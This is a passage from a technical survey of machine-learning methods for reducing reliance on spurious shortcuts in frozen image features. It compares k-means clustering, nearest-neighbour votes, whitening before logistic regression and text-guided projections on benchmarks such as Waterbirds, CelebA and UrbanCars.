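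These gains are small, which also suggests that most of the improvement over standard training comes from fitting a new classifier on class-balanced held-out data, and only a little from covering several hidden groups. The results may also depend on group labels, because To and colleagues write that they chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on part of the validation set, and they don't say that the experiments in the table were an exception.

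### Choosing k without group labels

With a small set of group labels, one could try several values of $k$ and keep the one that gives the best worst-group accuracy. Without them, a common substitute is the silhouette score, which measures how much closer an example is to its own cluster than to the next one. For example $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b_i$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

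$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)} .$$

The score is close to 1 for an example deep inside a compact, isolated cluster and close to 0 for one on a boundary. Unlike the sum of squared distances, its average doesn't automatically improve as $k$ grows. In the worked example, the average for k-means is about 0.59 with two clusters, 0.64 with three and 0.61 with four, so it is highest at the correct number, three.

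Sohoni and colleagues built an automatic procedure around this score:

1. Cluster each class with every $k$ from 2 to 10 and keep the clustering with the highest average silhouette score.
2. Split each of its clusters into five smaller ones.
3. Accept a smaller cluster only if its points have a higher silhouette score than before the split and if it contains a minimum number of examples.

The second step looks for small groups that the first missed, and the third discards meaningless fragments. Both steps were skipped when the features had been compressed to a single number, as for Waterbirds and CelebA, because the splits then tended to produce odd intervals.

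A high silhouette score shows that clusters are compact, but they may be compact for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. BiT features had a lower score than the network's own features on every dataset. On CelebA, choosing by silhouette score would therefore have ruled out the clusters that raised GEORGE's result from 53.7% to 87.3%.

Sohoni and colleagues also tested having the user fix $k$. They used a version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 95% of the 8s removed. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. A model trained in the standard way had 93.9% accuracy on its worst digit.

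| Clusters per class | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-digit accuracy | 95.0% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 94.4% | 90.8% |

The best number of clusters was five, which is also the number of digits in each class. Ten clusters worked almost as well, but 100 gave a result three points worse than no clustering. Trends were similar on the other datasets tested.

Tiny clusters harm GEORGE because group DRO concentrates on whichever cluster has the highest loss, which can easily be a handful of odd images. In last-layer retraining, the harm comes from balancing the clusters. With 20 clusters, the smallest of which has 5 examples, drawing equally from each without repeats leaves only 100 examples to train a classifier with 2,048 features. If the user instead repeats examples from the small clusters, the classifier can memorise them.

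Mislabelled examples can look like a rare group, which makes tiny clusters even riskier. Sohoni and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some examples and found that GEORGE still worked if they discarded small clusters, as long as each class had fewer wrong labels than its rarest group had members. A minimum cluster size is therefore a sensible precaution, but it must be smaller than the smallest group worth protecting, and the user may not know that group's size.

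Another option is to judge the finished classifier by its accuracy on the worst cluster of a validation set. For networks with standard training, this overestimated the true worst-group accuracy, giving 76.8% instead of 63.3% on Waterbirds and 56.7% instead of 40.3% on CelebA. But it was much closer than average accuracy, which exceeded 95% on both datasets.

GEORGE reached 76.2% on Waterbirds when Sohoni and colleagues used worst-cluster accuracy to decide when to stop training, compared with 83.8% when they used true group labels. Most of the gap came from weighting the validation groups to be as rare as in training. Without these weights, GEORGE reached 83.3% with the same criterion. Worst-cluster accuracy has another weakness for choosing $k$, because each value of $k$ produces different clusters and therefore a different test. More clusters will tend to give a lower worst-cluster accuracy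 even if the classifier stays the same.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares k-means with non-negative matrix factorisation on whether the same clusters reappear when the network is retrained. The latter approximates a table $V$ of non-negative numbers, with one row per example, by a product $WH$ of two smaller non-negative tables. The $k$ rows of $H$ are typical patterns, and each row of $W$ records how strongly one example shows each pattern. An image can therefore belong partly to several groups, whereas k-means assigns it to exactly one.

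Achara and colleagues assigned held-out images to eight groups, ranked the images by their group's error rate, and selected the top fifth. They repeated this for independently trained networks and measured how much the selections overlapped. Two random fifths would share 20% of their images on average. Across five datasets and two architectures, the overlap was 25% to 37% for k-means and 26% to 53% for matrix factorisation. Matrix factorisation had the higher overlap in every combination except a ResNet on skin lesions. It also captured more of the networks' errors in all ten combinations, such as 63.5% versus 56.9% for a vision transformer on CelebA.

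These results may not carry over to last-layer retraining, because Achara and colleagues grouped maps of the image regions behind each prediction rather than frozen features, and they didn't refit a classifier. Part of the advantage may also come from the ranking, since k-means gives all images in a group the same error rate while matrix factorisation gives each image its own mixture. A ResNet-50's frozen features are non-negative, so one could factorise them directly, but many other backbones produce features with negative values.

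Stability is only a minimum requirement. In the worked example, k-means with two clusters would put its boundary near 2.3 on almost every new sample of the data, and would fail to separate the minority from the other points every time.

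## Nearest-neighbour classifiers and choosing the number of neighbours

K-means uses distances between frozen features to select examples for fitting a new last layer. A nearest-neighbour vote uses the same distances to make predictions, so it can replace the last layer. The vote can also correct wrong labels before logistic regression is fitted.

### Which examples count as near

Researchers usually normalise the features first. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification*, scaled each vector to length one, subtracted the mean of the stored vectors and ranked the stored examples by Euclidean distance $d$. They then gave closer neighbours more influence:

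$$p(c\mid z)=\frac{\sum_{i\in N_k(z),\,y_i=c}e^{-d(z,z_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i\in N_k(z)}e^{-d(z,z_i)/\tau}} .$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how quickly a neighbour's weight decreases with distance. When $\tau$ is very large, all $k$ neighbours count equally, and when it is very small, only the nearest one affects the prediction.

Other studies use cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors of length one, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both give the same neighbours. If the features are not scaled to length one, the neighbours can differ, because Euclidean distance also depends on the vectors' lengths.

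Neither distance depends on the labels, which is the main difference from logistic regression. Suppose a bird feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and a background feature is $+2$ or $-2$. Two images that differ only in the bird have a squared distance of 4, and two that differ only in the background have a squared distance of 16. A waterbird on land is then closer to a landbird on land than to a waterbird on water. Logistic regression without a penalty would make the same predictions as if the background feature were $+1$ or $-1$, because it would halve that feature's weight.

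Something similar happens with images of tissue, because hospitals stain and scan their samples differently. To measure the effect, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, computed frozen features for 2,000 image patches with ten public pathology models. The patches covered five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch $i$, they checked which of its 50 nearest neighbours shared its cancer type $y_i$ and which shared its centre $c_i$, and took the ratio of the totals:

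$$R_{50}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_{j\in N_{50}(i)}\mathbf{1}[y_j=y_i]}{\sum_i\sum_{j\in N_{50}(i)}\mathbf{1}[c_j=c_i]} .$$

Nine of the ten models scored below one, meaning that a patch's nearest neighbours shared its hospital more often than its disease. Virchow2 scored 1.2. Skewed data can't easily explain the low scores, since every available combination of hospital and cancer type contributed 100 patches. The true imbalance may be larger, because neighbours from the same slide share both hospital and disease, which pulls the ratio towards one.

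The hospital also affected the errors. De Jong and colleagues looked at misclassified patches of breast and colon cancer, the two types that all five centres supplied. If the hospital played no role, about a fifth of the neighbours that voted for the wrong class would come from the same hospital as the patch. For one model, Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours did.

Logistic regression on the same features predicted the cancer type better than a vote of three neighbours, but it also predicted the hospital better. With Phikon-v2 it reached 83% for cancer type and 99.3% for hospital, and it tended to misclassify the same patches that the vote had misclassified because of their hospital. De Jong and colleagues did not measure worst-group accuracy, so their results don't show how much less accurate either classifier is on any particular group.

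A later evaluation of 20 pathology models, summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), found none that was fully robust to differences between hospitals. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) criticises a newer form of the index for silently leaving out images without suitable neighbours, so two models' scores may be based on different images.

Nearest neighbours can help diagnose a model's problems even when their votes predict the class poorly. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020) describes finding possible shortcuts in a language model by reading the training examples nearest to the inputs it misclassified. Close pairs of examples from different classes can also be a warning sign of shortcuts.

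### Why the best number of neighbours depends on group balance

In the earlier example with two frozen features, the bird feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and the background feature 95%. With plenty of data, every new input has many stored examples with exactly the same features, and its $k$ neighbours are a random draw from them. When the bird feature indicates a waterbird and the background feature a landbird, 32% of the matching examples are waterbirds. Logistic regression computes the same probability, so when $k$ is large, the vote makes the same prediction, "landbird".

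| Neighbours | Skewed data, average accuracy | Skewed data, minority groups | Balanced data, every group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 29% | 82% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 22% | 88% |
| 11 | 94.5% | 9% | 90% |
| very many | 95.0% | 0% | 90% |

On skewed data, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier does better on the minority groups than logistic regression, which misclassifies every example in them, because it sometimes copies a rarer label by chance. Increasing the number of neighbours, $k$, removes these chance successes but raises average accuracy, so choosing $k$ by average accuracy gives the worst value for the minority groups. Once the groups are balanced, increasing $k$ improves accuracy on every group.

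A classic guarantee for nearest neighbours also concerns only average error. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) recounts that Cover and Hart showed in 1967 that the error rate is at most twice the best achievable. In the example, using one neighbour gives an error rate of 7.1%, well under twice the best possible classifier's 5%, but it mislabels 71% of the minority examples.

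### A vote among the Waterbirds training images

In real data, a minority group can also have too few members to win the vote. Suppose the background dominates the distances in Waterbirds, so that a new waterbird on a land background is near only other images with land backgrounds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds on land. An unweighted vote with an odd $k$ needs $(k+1)/2$ waterbirds to return "waterbird". That is all 56 when $k=111$ and 57 when $k=113$, so with $k=113$ the vote can't return "waterbird" even if the 56 are the closest images.

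The practical limit is usually much lower. Let $r$ be how many times likelier a stored waterbird on land is than a stored landbird on land to be among the neighbours. The waterbirds' expected share of the neighbours is then

$$\frac{56\,r}{56\,r+3498},$$

which exceeds one half only if $r$ is above 62. If the bird's shape has a modest effect on distance, say $r=3$, the share is 4.6%. Treating the neighbours as independent draws, one neighbour gives the right answer 4.6% of the time and three neighbours 0.6%.

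If only 56 stored images are kept from each group, the share of neighbours from the correct class becomes $r/(r+1)$, which is above one half whenever $r$ is above one. With $r=3$ the share is 75%, and the vote is right 75% of the time with one neighbour, 84% with three and 97% with eleven. The background still determines which images are near, but each background now has equally many stored images of each class. $k$ still has an upper limit, because a vote of all 112 stored images on land would always be a tie.

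Balancing only the classes helps much less. It leaves about 1,057 landbirds and the same 56 waterbirds on land, so $r$ would have to exceed 19.

Keeping 224 of 4,795 images looks wasteful, but there is some theory in its favour. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, study methods that assume little more than that class probabilities vary smoothly. In their setting there is one feature, and one class is rarer in training than at test time. They prove that for any method, some data distribution makes the expected error exceed the best achievable by at least

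$$\frac{1}{600\,n_{\min}^{1/3}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of examples from the rarer class. The number of majority examples doesn't appear, so in the worst case adding more of them cannot remove this limit. A simple method that cuts the feature's range into intervals and takes a vote in each achieves the same rate on a subsampled dataset. Chatterji and colleagues prove a similar result for two groups whose features barely overlap.

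For 56 examples the bound is only 0.0004, so it is more useful for showing how errors shrink than how large they are. Halving the bound takes eight times as many minority examples. Methods that exploit more structure can outperform subsampling, and logistic regression assumes a lot of structure.

### Weighting the votes

Dividing each neighbour's vote by the size of that neighbour's group is an alternative to discarding images. One waterbird on land then outweighs 62 landbirds on land. If the bird's shape has the same effect for both classes ($r=3$), a weighted vote of 41 neighbours correctly classifies about 85% of waterbirds on land and 80% of landbirds on land.

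With a single neighbour, however, these weights have no effect, since that neighbour determines the prediction whatever its weight. Subsampling still works because it changes which image is nearest. The same difference between weighting and subsampling arose for logistic regression with more features than examples. Both methods need group labels for the stored images.

Weighting neighbours by distance doesn't require group labels, but it only helps if birds of the same kind are already closer together. Suppose the waterbirds on land lie at a cosine distance of 0.2 from the new image and the landbirds at 0.4. With $\tau=0.07$, a common choice, each waterbird counts about 17 times as much as a landbird, so the 56 waterbirds could outvote more than 900 landbirds. If the distances were equal, the limit would again be 111 neighbours.

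Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of weighting neighbours' votes on ImageNet, using frozen DINOv2 features, in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*. Accuracy fell as $k$ became large with equal votes and with two kinds of distance weights. They attribute this to giving distant neighbours too much weight. With their own rule, which gives the neighbour at rank $i$ a weight of $1/(2+i)$, accuracy rose with $k$ and then levelled off. In the Waterbirds example, this rule would let the 56 top-ranked waterbirds outvote more than a thousand landbirds ranked below them.

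The choice of weights made little difference in one comparison. Average accuracy was 83.2% with equal votes and 83.6% with rank weights, compared with 81.1% for a single neighbour. Because these are averages, it is an open question whether rank weights protect minority groups in practice.

### Wrong labels and very small votes

Small votes suit skewed data but suffer most from labelling errors. Suppose all the neighbours truly belong to the right class, but each stored label is wrong with some fixed probability. The vote then gives the wrong answer this often:

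| Wrong labels | 1 neighbour | 3 neighbours | 11 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 8% |

This assumes that the errors are independent. If they cluster, a larger vote may include several wrong labels. *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* (2020) reports a simulation with 100 correctly labelled points, 100 mislabelled points on a grid and votes of ten neighbours. Test accuracy fell as the mislabelled points moved closer together.

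Choosing the number of neighbours is therefore difficult when the labels are noisy and the minority group is small. Using more neighbours reduces the effect of the noise, but the minority group may have too few examples to win the larger vote.

### Measured worst-group accuracy

There is little evidence on the worst-group accuracy of nearest-neighbour votes. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful comparison, using a single nearest neighbour as a baseline for a different method. It also reports classifiers trained on the same frozen features, one with standard training and one with group DRO. These were probably linear, in which case standard training amounts to logistic regression.

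For each prediction, they drew up to 512 labelled examples with equal classes. The minority groups made up 10% of each class, except in CelebA, where non-blond men and women were equally common and only blond men were rare. They then classified one test example, drawn so that all groups were equally likely, and repeated this 8,192 times. With 512 examples, the worst-group accuracies were:

| Dataset | One neighbour | Standard training | Group DRO |
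|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.4% | 88.5% | 91.1% |
| Waterbirds-severe | 71.2% | 75.7% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 37.8% | 49.9% | 61.5% |
| MultiNLI (two classes) | 86.5% | 87.6% | 87.2% |

Using one neighbour worked best on Waterbirds because the DINOv2 features encode much more information about birds than about backgrounds. A linear classifier fitted to 512 examples recognised the bird about 95% of the time but the background only about 65%. With ResNet-50 features, the figures were about 85% and 81%, so the nearest-neighbour vote might well lose its advantage with that backbone.

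Harutyunyan and colleagues created Waterbirds-severe to test classifiers when the background strongly affects the features. They added a fixed vector to the features of every image with one background and subtracted it from the features of the rest. The vector's norm matched that of an average feature vector, so images with different backgrounds ended up far apart. Worst-group accuracy fell by 22 points for the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, 13 for standard training and 4 for group DRO, the only one of the three that uses group labels.

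On CelebA, more data hardly helped the nearest-neighbour classifier. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.9% with four examples and 37.8% with 512, while standard training improved from 30.7% to 49.9%. The worst group is presumably blond men. If a blond man's nearest neighbour were always a man but hair colour played no role, the neighbour would be blond 17% of the time. The observed accuracy is higher, so the distances do reflect hair colour, but too weakly to classify most blond men correctly.

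The composition of the stored set mattered more than its size. When Harutyunyan and colleagues stored all 4,795 Waterbirds training images, the one-nearest-neighbour classifier reached 90.0% worst-group accuracy. It reached 93.4% when they stored only 512 images with better balanced classes and groups. With standard training, the corresponding accuracies were 84.2% and 88.5%.

They chose the trained classifiers' settings by test accuracy. This gives those classifiers a slight advantage over the nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no settings to choose. They report that choosing the settings on separate data made no significant difference for Waterbirds. A bigger limitation is that they tested only $k=1$, and only on skewed samples. The worked examples suggest that voting among more neighbours would do better on balanced samples, but these experiments didn't test this.

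### Correcting labels before logistic regression

Labelling errors are especially harmful to methods that search for minority examples. Flipping 20% of the Waterbirds training labels at random would leave about 700 landbirds on land labelled "waterbird", along with 45 of the 56 real waterbirds on land. Only 6% of the land images with that label would show a waterbird. AFR upweights poorly predicted examples, so among these images it would mostly upweight mislabelled landbirds.

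Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, correct the labels first. (Two of them later co-wrote *Thumb on the Scale*.) Their correction can precede existing last-layer methods. In its simplest form, label spreading works like this:

1. Compute the frozen features of the held-out examples and link each example to its $k$ nearest neighbours.
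2. Replace each example's label with the most common label among its neighbours. Repeating this step lets labels spread further.
3. Retrain the last layer on the corrected labels.

In the conference version, *Enhancing Robustness of Last Layer Two-Stage Fair Model Corrections* (2024), Stromberg and colleagues report the best worst-group accuracy so far for a broad range of symmetric label noise, where labels of every class are equally likely to be wrong.

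A short calculation shows when such a correction should work. Let $p$ be the share of an example's neighbours that truly belong to its class, and let $\eta$ be the share of wrong labels. The share of neighbours that carry the example's true label is

$$p(1-\eta)+(1-p)\eta=\eta+p(1-2\eta).$$

For any $\eta$ below one half, this share exceeds one half exactly when $p$ does. Symmetric noise therefore doesn't change which class wins a very large vote, but it narrows the margin, so the vote needs more neighbours to be reliable. With $p=0.75$ and 30% wrong labels, the share is 60%. A single neighbour then gives the true label 60% of the time, which is worse than keeping the original labels, 70% of which were right. Eleven neighbours give the true label 75% of the time, and 51 neighbours about 93%.

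The calculation treats $p$ as fixed, but for a rare group $p$ falls as $k$ grows. A fifth of the Waterbirds training set contains about 11 waterbirds on land. If the background dominates the distances, each has at most ten others like it nearby, so a vote of 21 or more neighbours would relabel them all "landbird", even with clean labels. The new last layer would then learn from these images that birds on land are landbirds, which strengthens the shortcut.

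Label spreading is therefore riskiest when there is little noise to remove. The damage would barely lower average accuracy, because 11 images are about 1% of such a held-out set. A small set of examples with trustworthy class and group labels is a better basis for choosing $k$, or for deciding not to change the labels.

### Comparing the three algorithms

No published study seems to compare the worst-group accuracy of k-means, a nearest-neighbour vote and logistic regression on the same frozen features. Harutyunyan and colleagues did not use k-means. Le and colleagues refitted a last layer on samples from k-means clusters, but they used a different backbone and much more data, so their CelebA result is not comparable with the single-neighbour result.

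Comparisons of average accuracy are easier to find, but neither nearest neighbours nor a linear classifier is clearly better. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Jia and colleagues measured 72.7% for nearest neighbours and 76.0% for a linear classifier. With a vision transformer, nearest neighbours reached 77.3% and the linear classifier 75.7%. *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection* (Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2025) averaged accuracy over 12 medical datasets. With the backbone that was best for both methods, 11 neighbours reached 81.9% and a linear classifier 85.1%. None of these figures measures accuracy on minority groups separately.

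The two-feature example suggests that k-means and nearest neighbours may require features with opposite properties. Within one class, the bird feature has a variance of $4\cdot 0.9\cdot 0.1=0.36$ and the background feature has a variance of $4\cdot 0.95\cdot 0.05=0.19$. K-means with two clusters per class therefore splits each class by the bird feature. Sampling equally from the clusters then reduces the bird feature's weight in logistic regression to zero, so the classifier uses only the background.

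If the background feature is $\pm 1.5$ instead of $\pm 1$, its variance is 0.43 and k-means splits by background. Drawing equally from the clusters now balances the groups, and logistic regression is right 90% of the time in each group. A background feature that dominates the distances therefore helps k-means find the hidden groups, but it also surrounds minority examples with images of the wrong class. The added vector in Waterbirds-severe, which lowered the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy by 22 points, would probably have made k-means work better.

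## Transforming frozen features before fitting logistic regression

The results of k-means and nearest-neighbour votes depend directly on distances between frozen features. Logistic regression also depends on the scale of the features, because its penalty discourages the use of some directions in feature space more than others. Applying a linear map to the features before the fit changes how strongly the penalty discourages each direction.

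Applying a linear map to the frozen features can't add information. If the map is a matrix $A$ and the classifier has weights $u$, the score is $u^\top Az=(A^\top u)^\top z$, which is still a linear classifier on the original features $z$. The map only changes which of these classifiers the fit selects. Holstege and colleagues use whitening, which gives all directions the same variance. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) train a map on pairs of images that the backbone places too close together.

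### Why the penalty favours high-variance directions

Subtract the mean from the frozen features and let $\Sigma=U\Lambda U^\top$ be the eigendecomposition of their covariance matrix. The columns of $U$ are directions along which the features are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$. Leaving out directions with zero variance, define

$$\tilde z=\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top z,\qquad v=\Lambda^{1/2}U^\top w .$$

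The vector $\tilde z$ gives an example's position along each direction in standard deviations, and $v_j$ is the change in the score for a step of one standard deviation along direction $j$. The scores are the same as before, because $v^\top\tilde z=w^\top z$. The penalty looks different, however. Since $w=U\Lambda^{-1/2}v$ and multiplying by $U$ doesn't change a vector's length,

$$\tau\lVert w\rVert_2^2=\tau\sum_j\frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

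Suppose the background has a variance of 4 and the bird's shape a variance of 0.25. Making the score change by one per standard deviation adds a penalty of $\tau/4$ for the background and $4\tau$ for the shape, which is 16 times as large. The classifier will therefore mostly use the background, even if both predict the class equally well.

Whitening means fitting logistic regression on $\tilde z$ with the ordinary penalty $\tau\lVert v\rVert_2^2$, so that every direction costs the same.

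The maximum-margin classifier, which training without a penalty can approach, also favours high variance. It has the smallest $\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ among all classifiers with $y_i w^\top z_i\ge 1$ for every example. On whitened features, it instead minimises $\lVert v\rVert_2^2$, which is proportional to the sum of the squared margins $(y_i w^\top z_i)^2$. A classifier that uses the background gives most majority examples margins above the required 1, and after whitening these excess margins increase the quantity being minimised.

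Whitening doesn't help when the shortcut is the better predictor. In the earlier two-feature example, with plenty of data and a negligible penalty, logistic regression adjusts its weights to offset any rescaling, so it still gets every minority example wrong after whitening. Whitening should matter most when there are many features relative to the number of examples, or when the backbone separates the classes in its training set.

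### A test on artificial data

Holstege and colleagues generated 1,000 training examples with a core feature near $\pm1$, a spurious feature near $\pm5$ and a varying number of pure noise features. The core feature almost always matched the label. The spurious feature matched it 90% of the time in the training data but only half the time in the test data.

Without whitening, the classifier relied on the large spurious feature and used the noise features to fit the roughly 100 training examples that the spurious feature misclassified. Its test performance got worse as the number of noise features grew. With whitening, average and worst-group accuracy were nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. When there were more, both were still well above the results without whitening.

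They also derived the weights that the maximum-margin classifier approaches after whitening as the numbers of examples and noise features grow, with more noise features than examples. With this experiment's values, the core feature contributes about $\pm0.97$ to the score and the spurious feature only $\pm0.02$. Making the spurious feature larger doesn't change its contribution, because its weight shrinks in proportion.

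The same formulas show that whitening can amplify noise when there are only slightly more noise features than examples. The noise adds a random amount to the score of a new example, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 when there are twice as many noise features as examples, but about 1, as large as the core feature's contribution, when there are only 1% more. In the second case, some eigenvalues of the estimated covariance matrix are close to zero, and dividing by their square roots inflates directions that contain only noise. Holstege and colleagues therefore adjust the eigenvalues with a statistical shrinkage method before whitening, though the adjustment made no significant difference on the real benchmarks.

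### Whitening on the benchmarks

They then fitted logistic regression on frozen features from the backbone's own training set, using a ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT for MultiNLI. They balanced the classes in the two image datasets and chose the penalty by class-balanced validation accuracy, so the procedure needed no group labels.

Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing. It also gave a significant gain on CelebA but no significant change on MultiNLI. Results with newer backbones were similar, except that standardising the features worked about as well as whitening on CelebA.

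On Waterbirds with the ResNet-50, by contrast, whitening beat standardising by 23.6 points, and standardising was about 10 points worse than leaving the features untransformed. Standardising gives each feature a variance of one but leaves the correlations between features. If 100 standardised features all record the background, they form a single direction with a variance of 100, and the classifier can still use this direction with very little penalty. The original recipe for deep feature reweighting (DFR) includes standardising, so whitening is an obvious replacement to try.

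Holstege and colleagues tested this on DFR, automatic feature reweighting (AFR) and NeuronTune, which drops individual features that tend to be larger when the network is wrong. On Waterbirds, whitening improved DFR and AFR compared with both alternatives, but improved NeuronTune only compared with standardising. On CelebA and MultiNLI, whitening made no significant difference to worst-group accuracy, except that NeuronTune lost 0.8 points on MultiNLI. They suggest that the existing methods had already moved the classifier away from high-variance directions, so there was little left for whitening to correct.

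The method assumes that spurious features are the high-variance ones, and the MultiNLI result shows that this assumption can fail. Whitening also moved the classifier to lower-variance directions on MultiNLI, but worst-group accuracy hardly changed. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature and may be useful for the task. If the core feature has the highest variance, whitening removes a helpful preference for high-variance directions.

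Whitening also removes what k-means relies on to find hidden groups, so when using both, it is probably better to cluster the original features and whiten them only for the final fit.

### Removing a shortcut by describing it

Another approach is to describe the shortcut in words and remove the corresponding direction from the features. CLIP makes this possible because it maps images and texts into the same space, so the difference between its vectors for "water background" and "land background" should also capture how images with those backgrounds differ.

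RoboShot, which Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, asks a language model for misleading differences between the classes and turns each answer into a direction $v$. It then removes this direction from every image vector:

$$x\leftarrow x-\frac{\langle x,v\rangle}{\langle v,v\rangle}\,v .$$

It also asks for genuine differences, such as the shape of the beak, and amplifies those directions.

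Adila and colleagues illustrate this with an image of a landbird on water, whose vector is 0.7 "water" plus 0.3 "landbird". "Land" is the negative of "water", and "waterbird" is the negative of "landbird". If the text vector for the waterbird class is 0.4 "water" plus 0.6 "waterbird", the image's score for that class is $0.7\cdot0.4-0.3\cdot0.6=0.10$. Its score for the landbird class is $-0.10$, so CLIP misclassifies it. Suppose the language model's answer gives the imperfect direction 0.9 "water" plus 0.1 "landbird". Removing this direction from the image vector leaves $-0.02$ "water" and 0.22 "landbird", which scores 0.14 for the landbird class and $-0.14$ for the waterbird class.

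Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, have the language model write scene descriptions that combine each class with each suspected shortcut. They learn a linear projection that makes descriptions of the same class similar even if the backgrounds differ, and keeps descriptions of different classes apart even if the background is the same. A cheaper variant, PRISM-mini, puts the text vectors of the suspected shortcuts into the columns of a matrix $B$ and removes all of them at once with the projection

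$$P=I-B(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top .$$

*FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) instead uses non-linear maps that keep the features statistically dependent on the class while making them less dependent on an attribute that a person has named. When the images have no labels for this attribute, it uses CLIP's predictions in their place.

Molahasani and colleagues compared the methods on the same large CLIP model. Each method classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

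| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 36.4% | 72.8% |
| RoboShot | 45.2% | 82.6% |
| PRISM-mini | 69.5% | 82.6% |
| FairerCLIP | 78.1% | 86.1% |
| PRISM | 84.2% | 84.0% |

PRISM's gain on Waterbirds is striking because it uses no images to find the projection. But results depend heavily on the language model. On CelebA, PRISM's worst-group accuracy was 84.0% with GPT-4o but 58.9% with a Llama model, well below unchanged CLIP. RoboShot's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a smaller CLIP model ranged from 32.4% to 54.4% across four language models.

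Newer language models may name familiar shortcuts more reliably, but they can't deduce a shortcut from the class names alone if it arose by accident when the dataset was assembled.

### Two shortcuts at once

UrbanCars, a dataset introduced in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022), contains such a shortcut. Each image shows a car and a second object pasted onto a background. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. In the training set, the background matches the class 95% of the time, and so does the object, which might be a fire hydrant for urban cars and a cow for country cars. The two shortcuts are independent given the class, so both conflict with the class in only $0.05^2=0.25\%$ of the images, or about 20 of roughly 8,000.

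Reducing reliance on one of these shortcuts can increase the errors caused by the other. To see why, add an object feature to the two-feature example. Like the background, it is right 95% of the time, so it has the same weight of 2.94, while the core feature's weight is still 2.20. Balancing the backgrounds sets only the background's weight to zero. The accuracies are then:

| Images | Share | Original data | Background balanced | Both balanced |
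|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut misleads | 90.25% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Only the background misleads | 4.75% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Only the object misleads | 4.75% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Both mislead | 0.25% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Before balancing, a correct background cancels out a misleading object, and the core feature determines the prediction. Balancing reduces the background's weight to zero but leaves the object's weight unchanged. Nothing then offsets a misleading object, so accuracy on images with one falls from 90% to zero.

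Li and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks, though it was much weaker for DFR. They measured how far accuracy on each kind of image fell below the average accuracy, weighted by training proportions. With labels for the background only, DFR reduced the drop for misleading backgrounds from 14.6 to 9.8 points but increased the drop for misleading objects from 11.3 to 13.6. With labels for the object only, it reduced the drop for objects from 11.0 to 8.6 points but increased the drop for backgrounds from 15.4 to 19.1. The trade-off was far larger when they subsampled the data by background and trained the whole network on the subsample, which raised the drop for misleading objects to 36.4 points.

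DFR with labels for both shortcuts reduced both drops in accuracy. Accuracy on images where both shortcuts were misleading was still 45.2 points below average, compared with 69.2 points below after standard training.

Natural datasets can also contain several shortcuts. Li and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. When they refitted the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures, the model relied less on texture, but the watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 before refitting. This is only weak evidence that reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another, because the validation set has only 50 images of cartons and the difference is three images.

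### Text-guided methods on UrbanCars

Mertia and colleagues tested the text-guided methods on UrbanCars with frozen CLIP features. They classified the transformed features in two ways, by fitting a new logistic regression and by comparing the features with the class descriptions. The table shows the lowest accuracy among the groups in which both shortcuts are misleading.

| Method | Who names the shortcuts | Logistic regression | Comparison with text |
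|---|---|---|---|
| None | nobody | 38.7% | 0.0% |
| RoboShot | language model | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| PRISM | language model | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| PRISM-mini | language model | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| PRISM | person, correctly | 17.7% | 30.6% |
| PRISM-mini | person, correctly | 21.0% | 9.7% |
| FairerCLIP | person | 8.1% | 58.1% |
| Learned map | nobody | 81.2% | 81.2% |

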